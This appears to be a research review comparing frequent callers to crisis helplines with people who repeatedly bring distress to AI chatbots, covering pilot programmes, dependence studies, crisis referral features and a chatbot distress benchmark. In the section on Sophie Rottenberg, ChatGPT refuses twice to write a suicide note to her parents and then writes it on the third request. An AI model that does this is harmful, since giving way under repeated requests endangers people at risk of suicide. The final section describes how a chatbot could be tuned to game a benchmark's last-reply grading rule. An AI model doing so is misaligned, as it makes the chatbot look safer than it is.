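The caller may also lose continuity when they need it most. Someone in acute crisis between sessions can still ring the ordinary line, but whoever answers may know nothing about them. The specialist who knows them best therefore talks to them mostly when they are calmer.

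Pirkis and colleagues recognised that the model could backfire. A caller might come to depend on the specialist, or might use the new service as well as the ordinary line and call more overall. The service's name could also be a problem if it seemed to reward frequent calling. They recommended a pilot at a few centres, ideally with a randomised trial that compared the model with usual care and counted each person's calls to both services.

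They also intended the service to be temporary, to help people "move on with their lives". But Mishara and Côté think frequent callers often need longer-term support from the helpline, and that some will improve over time but most will not. If they are right, a timetable that tapers to monthly calls would end too early for many people.

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing care plans and planned contact with limits. In February 2026, LifeLine International still described the care-plan model as a proposal that service managers might wish to consider.

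### What happened when Lifeline called first

Lifeline Australia has since tried some similar ideas. Its *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025) describes an eight-month project in 2024 with 874 people who had each called at least 48 times in 90 days. Nine experienced, paid workers answered calls only from this group. They had coaching, clinical supervision and permission to depart from Lifeline's usual way of handling a call, which assumes the caller is ringing for the first time.

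The nine workers answered 5,413 calls, or 3% of those the 874 people made. The group must therefore have made about 180,000 calls, or roughly 26 per person each month. At the same pace, Lifeline would need about 300 such workers to answer every call. Training its existing workers in the new approach would be easier, and Lifeline now recommends doing so.

Callers were five times less likely to ring back within ten minutes after talking to one of the nine than after talking to other workers. This suggests they got more of what they wanted from the call, although it doesn't measure their health. The project also tested online self-help material. Callers were four times less likely to ring straight back when a worker had offered it, but workers chose whom to offer it to, probably people calm enough to use it. Short, solution-focused counselling did not suit most callers.

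The part closest to the Pirkis model was a programme in which workers rang callers outside moments of crisis and worked with them on coping strategies and a written plan for future crises. Participants' own calls to Lifeline fell from an average of 65 in the 30 days before the trial to 30 at follow-up, and their talking time from 22 hours to 11.

The average Lifeline participant talked for 22 hours in 30 days, which would have been over the limit at which Samaritans restricts a caller. Participants' talking time fell by 50% while Lifeline left its line open, almost the same as the 52% drop after the Samaritans branch in Alberta restricted repeat callers. Neither service had a comparison group, so some of each drop may have happened anyway. But if the two approaches produce similar drops, a helpline should first try the one that never turns callers away.

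The programme may also save staff time. Lifeline Australia's *Lifeline Calls You* describes what appears to be the same trial, in which one worker rang each participant twice a week for four weeks. If the calls caused the drop, eight calls saved 11 hours of talking in a month. Not counting preparation and training, that is a net saving unless the calls averaged over 80 minutes each.

Sixteen people completed the trial, which meant taking at least five of the eight calls. Most of them valued having the same worker and knowing when the call would come. One said that "not having to go over my whole backstory meant the world". Another had gone from calling daily to calling about once a week, and sometimes went to call but realised there was no need.

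The trial did not suit everyone. Some people noticed little difference from an ordinary call, and two felt they had to stay in the trial although it wasn't what they wanted. Most wanted a narrower time window for each call, because it was hard to stay somewhere private for two hours. The trial helped most when people had already begun to change something in their lives or were thinking about it. Workers had picked callers who seemed suitable, so other frequent callers might respond less well.

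Studies of similar programmes have not established whether planned contact improves callers' health. In one that Mishara and colleagues describe, trained helpers made 12 calls to each person. Participants were satisfied and some improved, but only 45% were still taking part at the end, and there was no comparison group. QLife, an Australian peer-support line for LGBTIQ+ people, pairs regular callers with a specialist peer supporter for three months. *Frequent callers still not a 'problem to solve'* (Potter, Tchan and Edwards, 2025) describes an evaluation that follows participants' suicidal thoughts, distress and recovery instead of focusing on whether they call less. Those are the right things to measure, though the conference abstract gives no scores.

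Lifeline Australia changed its view of frequent callers after its project. It had long wondered whether to link them to other services so that they would rely on it less. It now regards answering them, however often they call, as suicide prevention, because listening meets a need at that moment even if the person calls again. That is plausible, but the project did not measure whether the calls prevented suicide attempts.

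### Plans that any counsellor can follow

In the United States, 988 centres can write a plan for someone they know from earlier contacts without assigning that person a particular worker. Whoever answers follows the plan. The 988 Lifeline advises counsellors to be welcoming and to acknowledge that they know the person. For example, a counsellor might mention that they may have spoken earlier that day, then ask how the person has been since and whether they tried what they had planned.

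The counsellor also asks about suicide, as on every contact. If someone who is calling repeatedly in a short time isn't suicidal, they and the counsellor can agree on steps to take before calling again, such as 30 minutes of distraction or coping exercises, or contacting a friend. The centre passes the plan to its other counsellors. If the person calls back without having tried it, the next counsellor supports them, helps with whatever got in the way, and tells them they can call again once they have worked through the steps.

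This is, in effect, a very short call limit. It can space out calls on a bad evening, but it doesn't change the habits of someone who calls once a day. It also relies on an honest answer about suicide. Callers may say yes to avoid waiting, or no because they fear the police or hospital, a fear that 988 staff in Missouri described to Shields and colleagues.

If a caller needs ongoing help, counsellors can offer to ring a treatment provider with them, since the caller may already have struggled through a list of numbers alone. If the caller has a therapist, the centre can ask for permission to tell the therapist about the calls and work on a joint plan. Supervisors should review each plan regularly and update it as needed.

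Mishara and Côté also want a care plan for each frequent caller, based on the person's needs and resources. They specify that it should not be "a management plan", presumably because a helpline could write one of those mainly to reduce calls. None of their 11 recommendations is a limit. Most concern how counsellors talk to callers:

- Helplines should recruit warm, empathetic people, and give feedback to counsellors who sound bored or upset with a caller.
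- Counsellors should stop pushing solutions when a caller pushes back, and should not expect quick answers to problems that took years to develop.
- They should pay more attention to the person's strengths than to their difficulties.
- They need training in talking with people who are hard to follow, who have symptoms of psychosis or who live with chronic pain.
- Every call should include at least a brief risk check.

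Much of this would cost less than a specialist team. The plans themselves are more expensive because, as Mishara and colleagues point out, someone has to write them, check that staff follow them and keep them up to date. That would be hard for American centres, most of which are short of staff. An out-of-date plan could also be dangerous if it leads a counsellor to assume that a call is like the person's earlier ones.

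### Should callers be able to ask for a favourite counsellor?

988 Lifeline advises against transferring callers to a favourite counsellor. It warns that transfers risk reinforcing frequent contact and make a centre less productive, and it asks the counsellor who answers to explain that everyone there is trained to help. Mishara and Côté, by contrast, would keep a caller's relationship with a favourite counsellor where feasible.

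The worry about reinforcement makes sense for transfers on demand. If callers can reach a counsellor they like by ringing, they have a reason to ring more often, and to hang up and try again if somebody else answers. Mishara and colleagues add that having a single helper may make a caller more dependent and deprive them of other helpers' approaches, which might suit them better.

On the other hand, a helper who knows the caller can be consistent and doesn't need to hear the whole story again. Lifeline Australia found that callers became distressed and frustrated when they had to retell their stories, and that this was hard for workers too. A regular helper may also be more likely to notice changes, though one who has grown bored may notice less. Other services often turn frequent callers away, so a trusted counsellor may be hard to replace.

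Much of this disagreement disappears if the helper calls at agreed times. The same person then calls on Tuesday, for example, however often the caller has rung the line that week, so extra calls don't get them more time with that person. Callers in Barmann's study and in Lifeline's trial had a regular helper and planned calls, and both groups rang less. Neither study can separate the effect of the helper from that of the schedule, but both suggest that a continuing relationship need not increase calls.

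988 Lifeline already allows planned follow-up calls to familiar individuals, so a centre could have the same counsellor make those calls without going against the advice on transfers. Staff turnover is a more serious obstacle, because a caller who trusts one counsellor may be upset when that counsellor leaves. The centre should therefore introduce a second counsellor early on. Pirkis and colleagues would let callers move between specialists, which would make a departure easier to handle.

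An AI companion offers a regular relationship on demand, which 988 Lifeline wants to avoid. If it remembers earlier conversations, users don't have to repeat themselves, just as they wouldn't with a regular counsellor. But they can reach it at any hour, so it lacks the schedule that may have reduced calls in these studies.

### Safety plans and follow-up calls

A safety plan is a person's own list of what to do when suicidal thoughts return. Shields and colleagues describe a standard version with six parts: warning signs, ways of coping alone, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, emergency contacts, and steps to make the home safer. They consider safety planning effective at preventing suicide, but most of the evidence comes from patients with an established relationship with a clinician, and some comes from emergency departments and psychiatric wards. They found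 that evidence is lacking for crisis lines such as 988.

In a survey, 97 staff at Missouri's 988 centres rated safety planning as acceptable, appropriate and feasible, with average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5. Staff with graduate degrees rated it about 0.35 to 0.5 points lower. These ratings show that counsellors are willing to use safety plans, but they don't show whether the plans make callers safer.

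The plans may be harder to write with frequent callers. Many of them live alone, and someone with no one to turn to can't list people to ask for help. Others have spent years trying things that didn't work and reject every suggestion. One counsellor told Shields and colleagues that a whole call can be spent breaking down barriers to a single part of the plan.

Frequent calls could help a person build a fuller plan than one conversation could produce. If the centre keeps the unfinished plan, the next counsellor can work on another part, and the caller could report which steps have helped. If counsellors start a new plan each time, they lose that opportunity and the caller has to repeat their story.

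988 centres must offer follow-up to people who have had suicidal thoughts. Under 988 Lifeline's rules, those who agree should receive at least two contacts, the first typically within one to three days. If someone doesn't answer, the centre should try at least three times. The counsellor checks the person's suicide risk, goes back over the safety plan with them, and helps connect them to other services.

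The rules suit a single crisis better than a recurring one. Read literally, they would entitle someone who reports suicidal thoughts every night for a month to at least 60 follow-up contacts, which no centre could sensibly provide. Someone who calls just as often but isn't suicidal is not guaranteed any follow-up, although a centre may offer it. For both people, a regular weekly call would make more sense than a new round of follow-up after each contact.

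### Case management for people who often call ambulances

The strongest comparison of planned support with usual care comes from ambulance services. In *Strategies to manage emergency ambulance telephone callers with sustained high needs*, Watkins, Aslam and colleagues (2025) studied four British services that used case management in some areas but not others. In case management, staff from emergency, primary and social care meet to review a patient's needs and plan their care.

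The study covered adults who met the national definition of a frequent caller in 2018, which is five or more emergency calls in a month or 12 in three months. In case management areas, they could be referred to a team from several services. Elsewhere they received usual care, which typically meant letters to the patient and their doctor, flags that prompted call handlers to follow a care plan, and sometimes the involvement of other services, including the police. Because usual care could already include a care plan, the study tests the extra value of the team rather than the value of having a plan at all.

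*Effectiveness of Multidisciplinary “Case Management” Approaches to the Management of Patients* (Watkins, Aslam and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of patients using hospital, ambulance and death records over six months. It has an important advantage over Lifeline's trial because where patients lived determined which kind of care they could get, so the groups did not differ simply because more motivated people had signed up.

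| Within six months | Case management areas (550 people) | Usual care areas (633 people) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 10.5% | 14.1% | 0.71 (0.47–1.09) |
| Had an emergency hospital admission | 67.5% | 66.7% | 1.11 (0.83–1.49) |
| Went to an emergency department | 76.9% | 73.9% | 1.09 (0.76–1.55) |
| Called an ambulance again | 87.8% | 86.1% | 1.20 (0.79–1.81) |
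| Average ambulance calls per person | 17.2 | 15.4 | 1.06 (0.93–1.21) |
| Had a planned hospital admission | 14.7% | 8.5% | 1.80 (1.20–2.71) |

(The ratios are odds ratios, except for average calls, where the figure is a ratio of rates.)

The main outcome, death or any emergency contact, occurred for 95.6% of people in case management areas and 94.9% of the others, so it could show little difference between the groups. The average number of calls is more informative, since case management could have reduced it even if nearly everyone called at least once more. There was no sign that it did, and costs did not differ either. Only planned admissions differed clearly, and Watkins and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice.

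Many people in the case management areas may never have had a case manager, which makes any effect harder to see. Where records existed, services had referred only 39 of 97 eligible patients. The confidence interval includes a fall in calls of up to 7% across everyone eligible. If 40% of them were referred, and those patients called about as often as the rest, their calls could have fallen by around 17%. So case management may have helped somewhat, but it's unlikely to have halved calls.

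The results also show why trials need a comparison group. In the usual care areas, 98.9% of people dropped below the frequent-caller threshold at some point within six months. A service that had enrolled them in a new programme and checked then could have reported a near-perfect success rate. Yet their average number of calls over those six months was about the same as in the previous six, and 29% of those who dropped below the threshold later met it again. Lifeline's drop from 65 calls to 30 would be more convincing if it lasted for six months or more.

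Watkins and colleagues describe the existing evidence on whether case management reduces use of health services as mixed. They think small early evaluations without comparison groups had raised unrealistic hopes. In interviews with staff, they found that case management seemed to suit some kinds of need better than others, which may explain why it had no visible effect on such a varied group.

People who often call ambulances are a poor comparison for frequent callers to crisis lines. The ambulance callers had a median age of 65, and about one in eight died within six months. They called most often about falls, and heart emergencies were among the top three reasons. Someone who has fallen and can't get up needs help whatever is in their care plan, so these calls may be harder to prevent than calls for emotional support.

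People in both groups, though, are more likely to live alone and to have mental health problems. Both also bring needs that last for years to services built for short emergencies. Some people who often called ambulances told the researchers that suitable support had not been available when they needed it, and that they had no say in decisions about them. A care plan that professionals draw up in a meeting can easily leave the person out of decisions in the same way.

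Watkins and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, because they doubted that enough people would return a questionnaire. A patient who felt safer and less alone after six months, but still needed as many ambulances, would therefore count as not helped by case management.

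## Who brings distress to AI repeatedly, and what does it do to them?

OpenAI's figures suggest that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about possible plans or intentions to end their lives. The figures don't show how many of these people come back with the same distress. Studies of emotional use find that the heaviest users tend to be lonelier and more dependent, but the studies can't show whether the heavy use came before the loneliness and dependence or after. There is also evidence of benefit, most of it short-term.

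### How many people, and how many of them return?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gives the same estimate for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into more than one group.

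The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same share of 900 million is 1.35 million, the figure given in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), but this holds only if the share has not changed since October 2025.

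These are rough estimates. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that its software misses fewer people in danger, and it doesn't give an error rate. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who weren't in danger, that would account for 800,000 people, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. But the estimate also leaves out anyone who only hints at suicide and everyone who uses a different chatbot or a companion app.

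We can't tell from a weekly figure how many people are involved over a year, which is the biggest gap. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people had these conversations every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week. People who had them every week would be in lasting distress, much like frequent callers, while most of the 62 million would be having one terrible week. The truth is probably in between, since about a third of the people who used Hong Kong's text service came back within a year. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing the number of weeks in which it flagged each account.

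The study's message counts don't help much to show how often these users expressed attachment. About 0.03% of messages suggested heightened attachment, a fifth of the share of users. If those users wrote as many messages as everyone else, one in five of their messages would show attachment, but if they wrote ten times as many, it would be one in fifty. The share of users doesn't distinguish a person who talks of little else from one who mentions it once in a long week of chatting.

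Many more people use AI for emotional support without being in danger. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites research finding that about one in five US adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. These percentages count people who asked once together with people who ask every night.

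*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions to find out why people choose AI. Users liked that it was always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and that they weren't burdening anybody. Lifeline's frequent callers also valued anonymity and the freedom to call as often as they liked. Not feeling like a burden may be more specific to AI. Researchers in the French hotline trial suspected that many patients hadn't called because they were afraid of disturbing others, and a chatbot largely removes that fear.

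### A small group has most of the emotional conversations

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured how unevenly people use ChatGPT for emotional conversations. They studied the roughly 6,000 people who spoke mostly English and had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Software labelled each conversation for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection.

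Even among these heavy users, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers calculated the share of each person's conversations that showed a sign, so nobody looked more emotional simply because they talked more. Lifeline's records of suicide flags did not adjust for how much each person talked.

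Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most and rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives explained the increases.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of two dedicated companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, leaving out histories that consisted only of role-play. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, which the researchers define as reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They found at least one such behaviour in 63.2% of the histories and visible harm in 12 of them (10.5%).

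The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it may seem, because longer chat histories, like frequent callers' records, have more chances to collect a flag. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained one of the behaviours. The typical donor's history had 47 messages, about half of them the user's own, so if the behaviours were spread evenly across users' messages, around 90% of histories would contain at least one. The actual share is lower, which suggests that the behaviours cluster in some people's chats.

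The 10.5% figure may be too low, since someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to a companion. The donors also chose to share their chats, and people with the most painful histories may have kept theirs private.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full a trial by the same OpenAI and MIT team. The team randomly assigned adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The team asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

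The table shows the regression coefficients for the main results. A positive number means a higher score.

| Outcome at the end (scale) | More time per day | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal instead of open-ended topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

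People who spent more time with ChatGPT also socialised less with other people (−0.05). But the researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so these results can't show that longer use caused the loneliness. Lonely people may chat for longer, or something else could cause both. For example, a breakup in the second week might make a participant lonelier and lead them to talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for a change during the month.

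The other two columns come from random assignment, so they are better evidence of cause. On average, talking about personal matters did not make people more dependent, and seems to have made them slightly less so. But the conversations were fairly gentle, with prompts about gratitude and treasured memories, and conversations about suicidal thoughts may have different effects. Among people who already socialised little, those assigned personal topics socialised even less by the end.

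Even these comparisons are flawed because the researchers adjusted them for time spent. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice, but someone who spent that long on text was keener than most text users. Comparing these two users could make text look worse even if it had no effect.

The ChatGPT trial also included hardly anyone who resembled a frequent caller. Its heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the 28 days, while participants in Lifeline's trial of planned calls had averaged 22 hours on the phone in the 30 days before that trial. Most people in the ChatGPT trial did little more than the required five minutes, and their dependence scores after the first week averaged 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

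In OpenAI and MIT's study of ordinary ChatGPT use, voice conversations triggered most of the emotional labels 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. In their trial, where the researchers decided who used voice, text conversations showed the most emotional signs overall. The difference in ordinary use therefore probably came from who chooses voice and what they use it for, rather than from voice itself.

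Surveys of companion users have the same problem. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. People who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), and the link was stronger among those who used it intensively or told it more about themselves. But more intensive use of any kind was associated with higher well-being, the opposite of what we would expect if heavy use were harmful in itself.

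In one survey, people with fewer close contacts were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. This could mean that isolated people seek out AI, but participants were surveyed only once, so their networks could also have shrunk after they started using it. The link was also weak, since network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used it mainly for companionship.

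### What a year of follow-up adds

A 2024 experiment by Chandra and colleagues had the comparison group that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. It assigned 89 people to use an AI system for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, in social and emotional scenarios such as talking through personal struggles. Another 60 people carried on as usual. The people assigned to use the AI became more attached to it, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence.

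Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of these 149 people again a year later. They found no lasting difference between the two groups, so they combined them to see what predicted problematic use, which they define as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with their life. Problematic use was uncommon, with an average score of 1.62 out of 5 and only seven people above the midpoint.

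People with stronger practical, social, entertainment or escape motives for using AI in 2024 reported more problematic use in 2025. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties seemed to matter more than how often they used it. It accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency of use.

That is a useful lead for companies, which tend to track how much people use their products. But the 60% is unstable in such a small sample, and Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time. The two measures also overlap, because the problematic use scale covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who uses AI to manage their feelings will therefore score higher almost by definition. The researchers left out an item about trying and failing to cut down, which is central to dependence,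 because another measure in the survey covered it.

In the study, people's loneliness in 2024 was almost unrelated to their problematic use a year later (a correlation of 0.03), which is weak evidence that lonely people are not much more prone to it. But their loneliness in 2025 was moderately related to their problematic use that year (0.29). The sample is too small to rely on these results, and the people who dropped out were more likely to have had a mental health condition at the start.

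### Evidence that it helps

Some experiments summarised by Suh and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eases loneliness for a while, especially when the person feels heard. They also cite a review in which chatbots built for mental health care reduced depression and distress, though the long-term effects were uncertain. In other structured programmes, people who were lonelier or had less support from others gained more than most. This is encouraging because these people most resemble those who might use an AI companion repeatedly. But unlike a general chatbot, a structured programme has a fixed purpose and often an end.

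In the OpenAI and MIT trial, loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, but so did socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the change of season. Participants who were highly dependent on the chatbot after a week ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. A warmer AI may therefore be no worse for the people most at risk of dependence, although the same adjustment for time spent applies here.

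Some companion users also say that an AI eased their suicidal thoughts, according to studies that Nguyen and colleagues cite. These accounts deserve the same weight as those of callers who say a helpline helped them. They show that the person valued the contact, but not what would have happened without it. We also can't tell from relief alone whether repeated use is good for someone. Callers in Middleton's interviews felt better after each call, which was one reason they kept calling.

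### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, was looking for work when her mental health worsened in the autumn of 2024. She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

Months later, Rottenberg's best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log with NPR, and MPR News carried NPR's August 2026 report. Rottenberg had mostly used ChatGPT for recipes, job applications and puppy names, but she had also used a popular prompt from Reddit to turn it into a therapist called Harry.

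She told Harry that she was having suicidal thoughts and that they were getting in the way of her recovery. Her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her parents knew about her sleeplessness and anxiety and, by Thanksgiving, her depression, but neither they nor her best friend knew how bad it was. She also asked ChatGPT to write a note to her parents. It refused twice and wrote it the third time. Any of the people around her could have acted on that request.

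ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to get professional help, make a safety plan and call 988, although it is unclear whether she called. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts.

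Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her struggle to the people around her and might still be alive. She may be right, but nobody can know. Reiley also describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of falling apart, and shame might have kept her silent anyway. Still, Rottenberg was able to put her suicidal thoughts into words, and nobody who could have helped her heard them.

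One case can't show how often this happens, and people whom a chatbot helped through a hard time rarely make the news. But the case shows that a person can be at great risk without looking like a heavy emotional user. Most of Rottenberg's use was practical, so a company looking for people whose conversations were mostly emotional could easily have missed her. She also wasn't alone or without care.

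### How do these users compare with frequent callers?

People who repeatedly bring distress to AI may not be the same kind of people as frequent callers. The table sets out the evidence on four points.

| | Frequent callers | People who use AI for emotional support | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | In Sydney, 61% lived alone, compared with 38% of one-time callers | Character.AI users with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship (Zhang and colleagues) | Measured in both groups, in different ways |
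| Existing care | More likely than other patients to see psychologists and psychiatrists | Over a third of psychologists report that patients use AI as an extra source of mental health care (cited by Suh and colleagues) | Measured for callers, largely assumed for AI users |
| Night-time use | Lines are open at night | Users value AI's constant availability (Huang and colleagues) | Assumed for both |
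| Concentration of use | In Australia, 2.6% of callers made 60% of calls | Emotional signs were common only in the top tenth of heavy voice users (Phang and colleagues) | Measured in both groups, but not as the same thing |

Helplines and chatbots are most alike in how much of the distress comes from a small group of people, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Helplines count calls, so they can work out what share comes from their most frequent callers. The ChatGPT study measured how emotional each person's conversations were, and only among heavy users of one feature. A comparable figure would be the share of all conversations about suicidal thoughts that comes from the 1% of users who have the most such conversations.

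Isolation seems more typical of frequent callers, since many of them live alone. Among Character.AI users, having few contacts was only weakly linked to using it for companionship, and single people were slightly less likely than others to use it mainly for that purpose. But the people who joined the trials, answered the surveys or donated their chats were volunteers, who may be healthier and less isolated than the people a company most needs to understand.

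Age may be another similarity. Older participants were somewhat more likely to become dependent or report problematic use in both the OpenAI and MIT trial and the one-year follow-up. Frequent callers to Lifeline also tended to be older, but those in the general practice survey were mostly young. Both AI findings are also tentative, so a company shouldn't use age to decide who needs attention.

There is little evidence on how many AI users are already receiving care, but this affects what a companion should say. If many already have a therapist, as Rottenberg did, advice to find one won't help much. They may need help telling their therapist what they have already told the AI.

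## When should an AI companion send someone to other help?

An AI companion should make urgent help easy to reach whenever someone may be in danger, even if it has done so many times before. But repeating the same phone number does little to help someone who has already called it or explained why they won't. In one large recent test, chatbots that recognised a crisis nearly always offered some way to reach human help, but researchers know much less about what people do with those offers.

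### What do companies offer?

An AI companion can direct someone to other help in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the person in distress has to do. The chatbot can put a hotline number in its reply, or the app can show a banner next to the conversation. A one-tap link saves the person from dialling. In a warm handoff, the helper stays with the person until somebody else has answered. The company can also have staff review worrying conversations, or it can alert someone the user has chosen.

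*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a crisis panel that Google announced in April for its chatbot, Gemini. The panel appears when a conversation suggests a suicide or self-harm crisis, and it lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or open its website. The option to contact the crisis line stays visible for the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT shows a small message such as "Help is available" and links to helplines for the user's location, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*.

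Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared companies' public policies as of February 2026 in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a paper for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. They report that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, shows a crisis banner when software detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. xAI's Grok also gives crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently.

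| Form | What the person still has to do | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the reply | Dial or text, then explain everything | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Banner | Notice it and decide to use it | Claude |
| One-tap link | Tap, then explain everything | Gemini, ChatGPT |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Choose the contact in advance | ChatGPT |
| Human review | Nothing | ChatGPT, before it alerts a contact |
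| Warm handoff | Agree to it | None known early in the year |

A one-tap link still falls well short of a warm handoff. OpenAI doesn't share the conversation with the crisis line, and the line's staff can't see the user's account. This protects privacy, but the user has to explain the situation again to a stranger. If the line is busy, OpenAI advises users to keep trying, or to use text or chat while they wait.

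Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed people at risk of self-harm directly to human support, a step known as a warm handoff. At a workshop in March, people from AI companies and mental health organisations described it as a largely unsolved problem. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which adolescents with depression or anxiety did better with warm handoffs than with electronic referrals. But the mental health service in that study was in the same clinic as the adolescents' doctor, while a chatbot would have to hand people over to phone lines that are often understaffed.

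A companion could already help a user reach a counsellor. It could offer to write a few sentences for the user to read to the counsellor, and keep talking until the user says someone has answered. People who have told their story many times might value this most.

### Can a trusted contact help?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that lets adults involve someone they know. The user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message, without details or a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and that they should check in.

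An alert like this might have reached Sophie Rottenberg's parents or best friend, but only if she had turned the feature on, and she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from them. Users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who feels ashamed may remove theirs when the warning appears, or stop mentioning suicide. The feature seems best suited to people who want somebody to know but find it hard to say, and it offers little to people who have no one to name as a contact.

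Alerts may also work less well over time, because a friend who gets the same one every week could start to take it less seriously, just as some helpline staff do with a familiar caller. OpenAI does not say whether it handles repeated alerts differently, and its launch announcement has no figures on what contacts do when they receive one. The user and the contact could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand what the contact will do after an alert, such as visit the user or call their therapist.

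### Do chatbots refer people to help?

The research behind an October 2026 TIME article on chatbots and distress is less alarming about referrals than the article suggests. TIME reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources (Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). In the research, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 AI models for the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and decided what a good reply to each should do. Three AI judges marked the models' replies. On a sample of conversations, the judges agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

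The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Models rarely moralised or wrote anything harmful. They were weaker at calming the situation (median 46.0%) and at giving useful resources (median 70.3%).

In 35.3% of the conversations where the model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one action the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service or suggesting a safety step. A reply could give the 988 number and still count as a miss. The figure drew attention, and *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) wrongly reported that the models had failed to direct users to a hotline in about 35% of conversations.

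Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of the conversations with a missing action. In 94.5% of them, the model had offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route. If every reply with no missing action included a route, models that recognised a crisis gave no route to help about 2% of the time (5.5% of 35.3%).

The 2% excludes about a third of the conversations because the model failed at least one criterion for recognising the crisis in them. Some of those replies may have been good enough, since the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the person's distress. The strongest model left out an action in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6%.

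### A test that rewards repetition

Rein and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation, reasoning that help mentioned earlier and then dropped doesn't help the user. In 21% of the longer conversations they examined closely, the model had suggested a way to get help earlier but left it out of the last reply. If they had given credit for anything the model said in the conversation, models would have met another 13.5% of the criteria.

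That choice matters a lot for repeated referrals. A company that wanted a high score would have its chatbot give the number in every reply, even if the user had just turned it down. The clinicians' marks matched the last-reply rule better than the alternative, but Rein and colleagues had told them to mark the last reply, so the match doesn't show that the rule is right.

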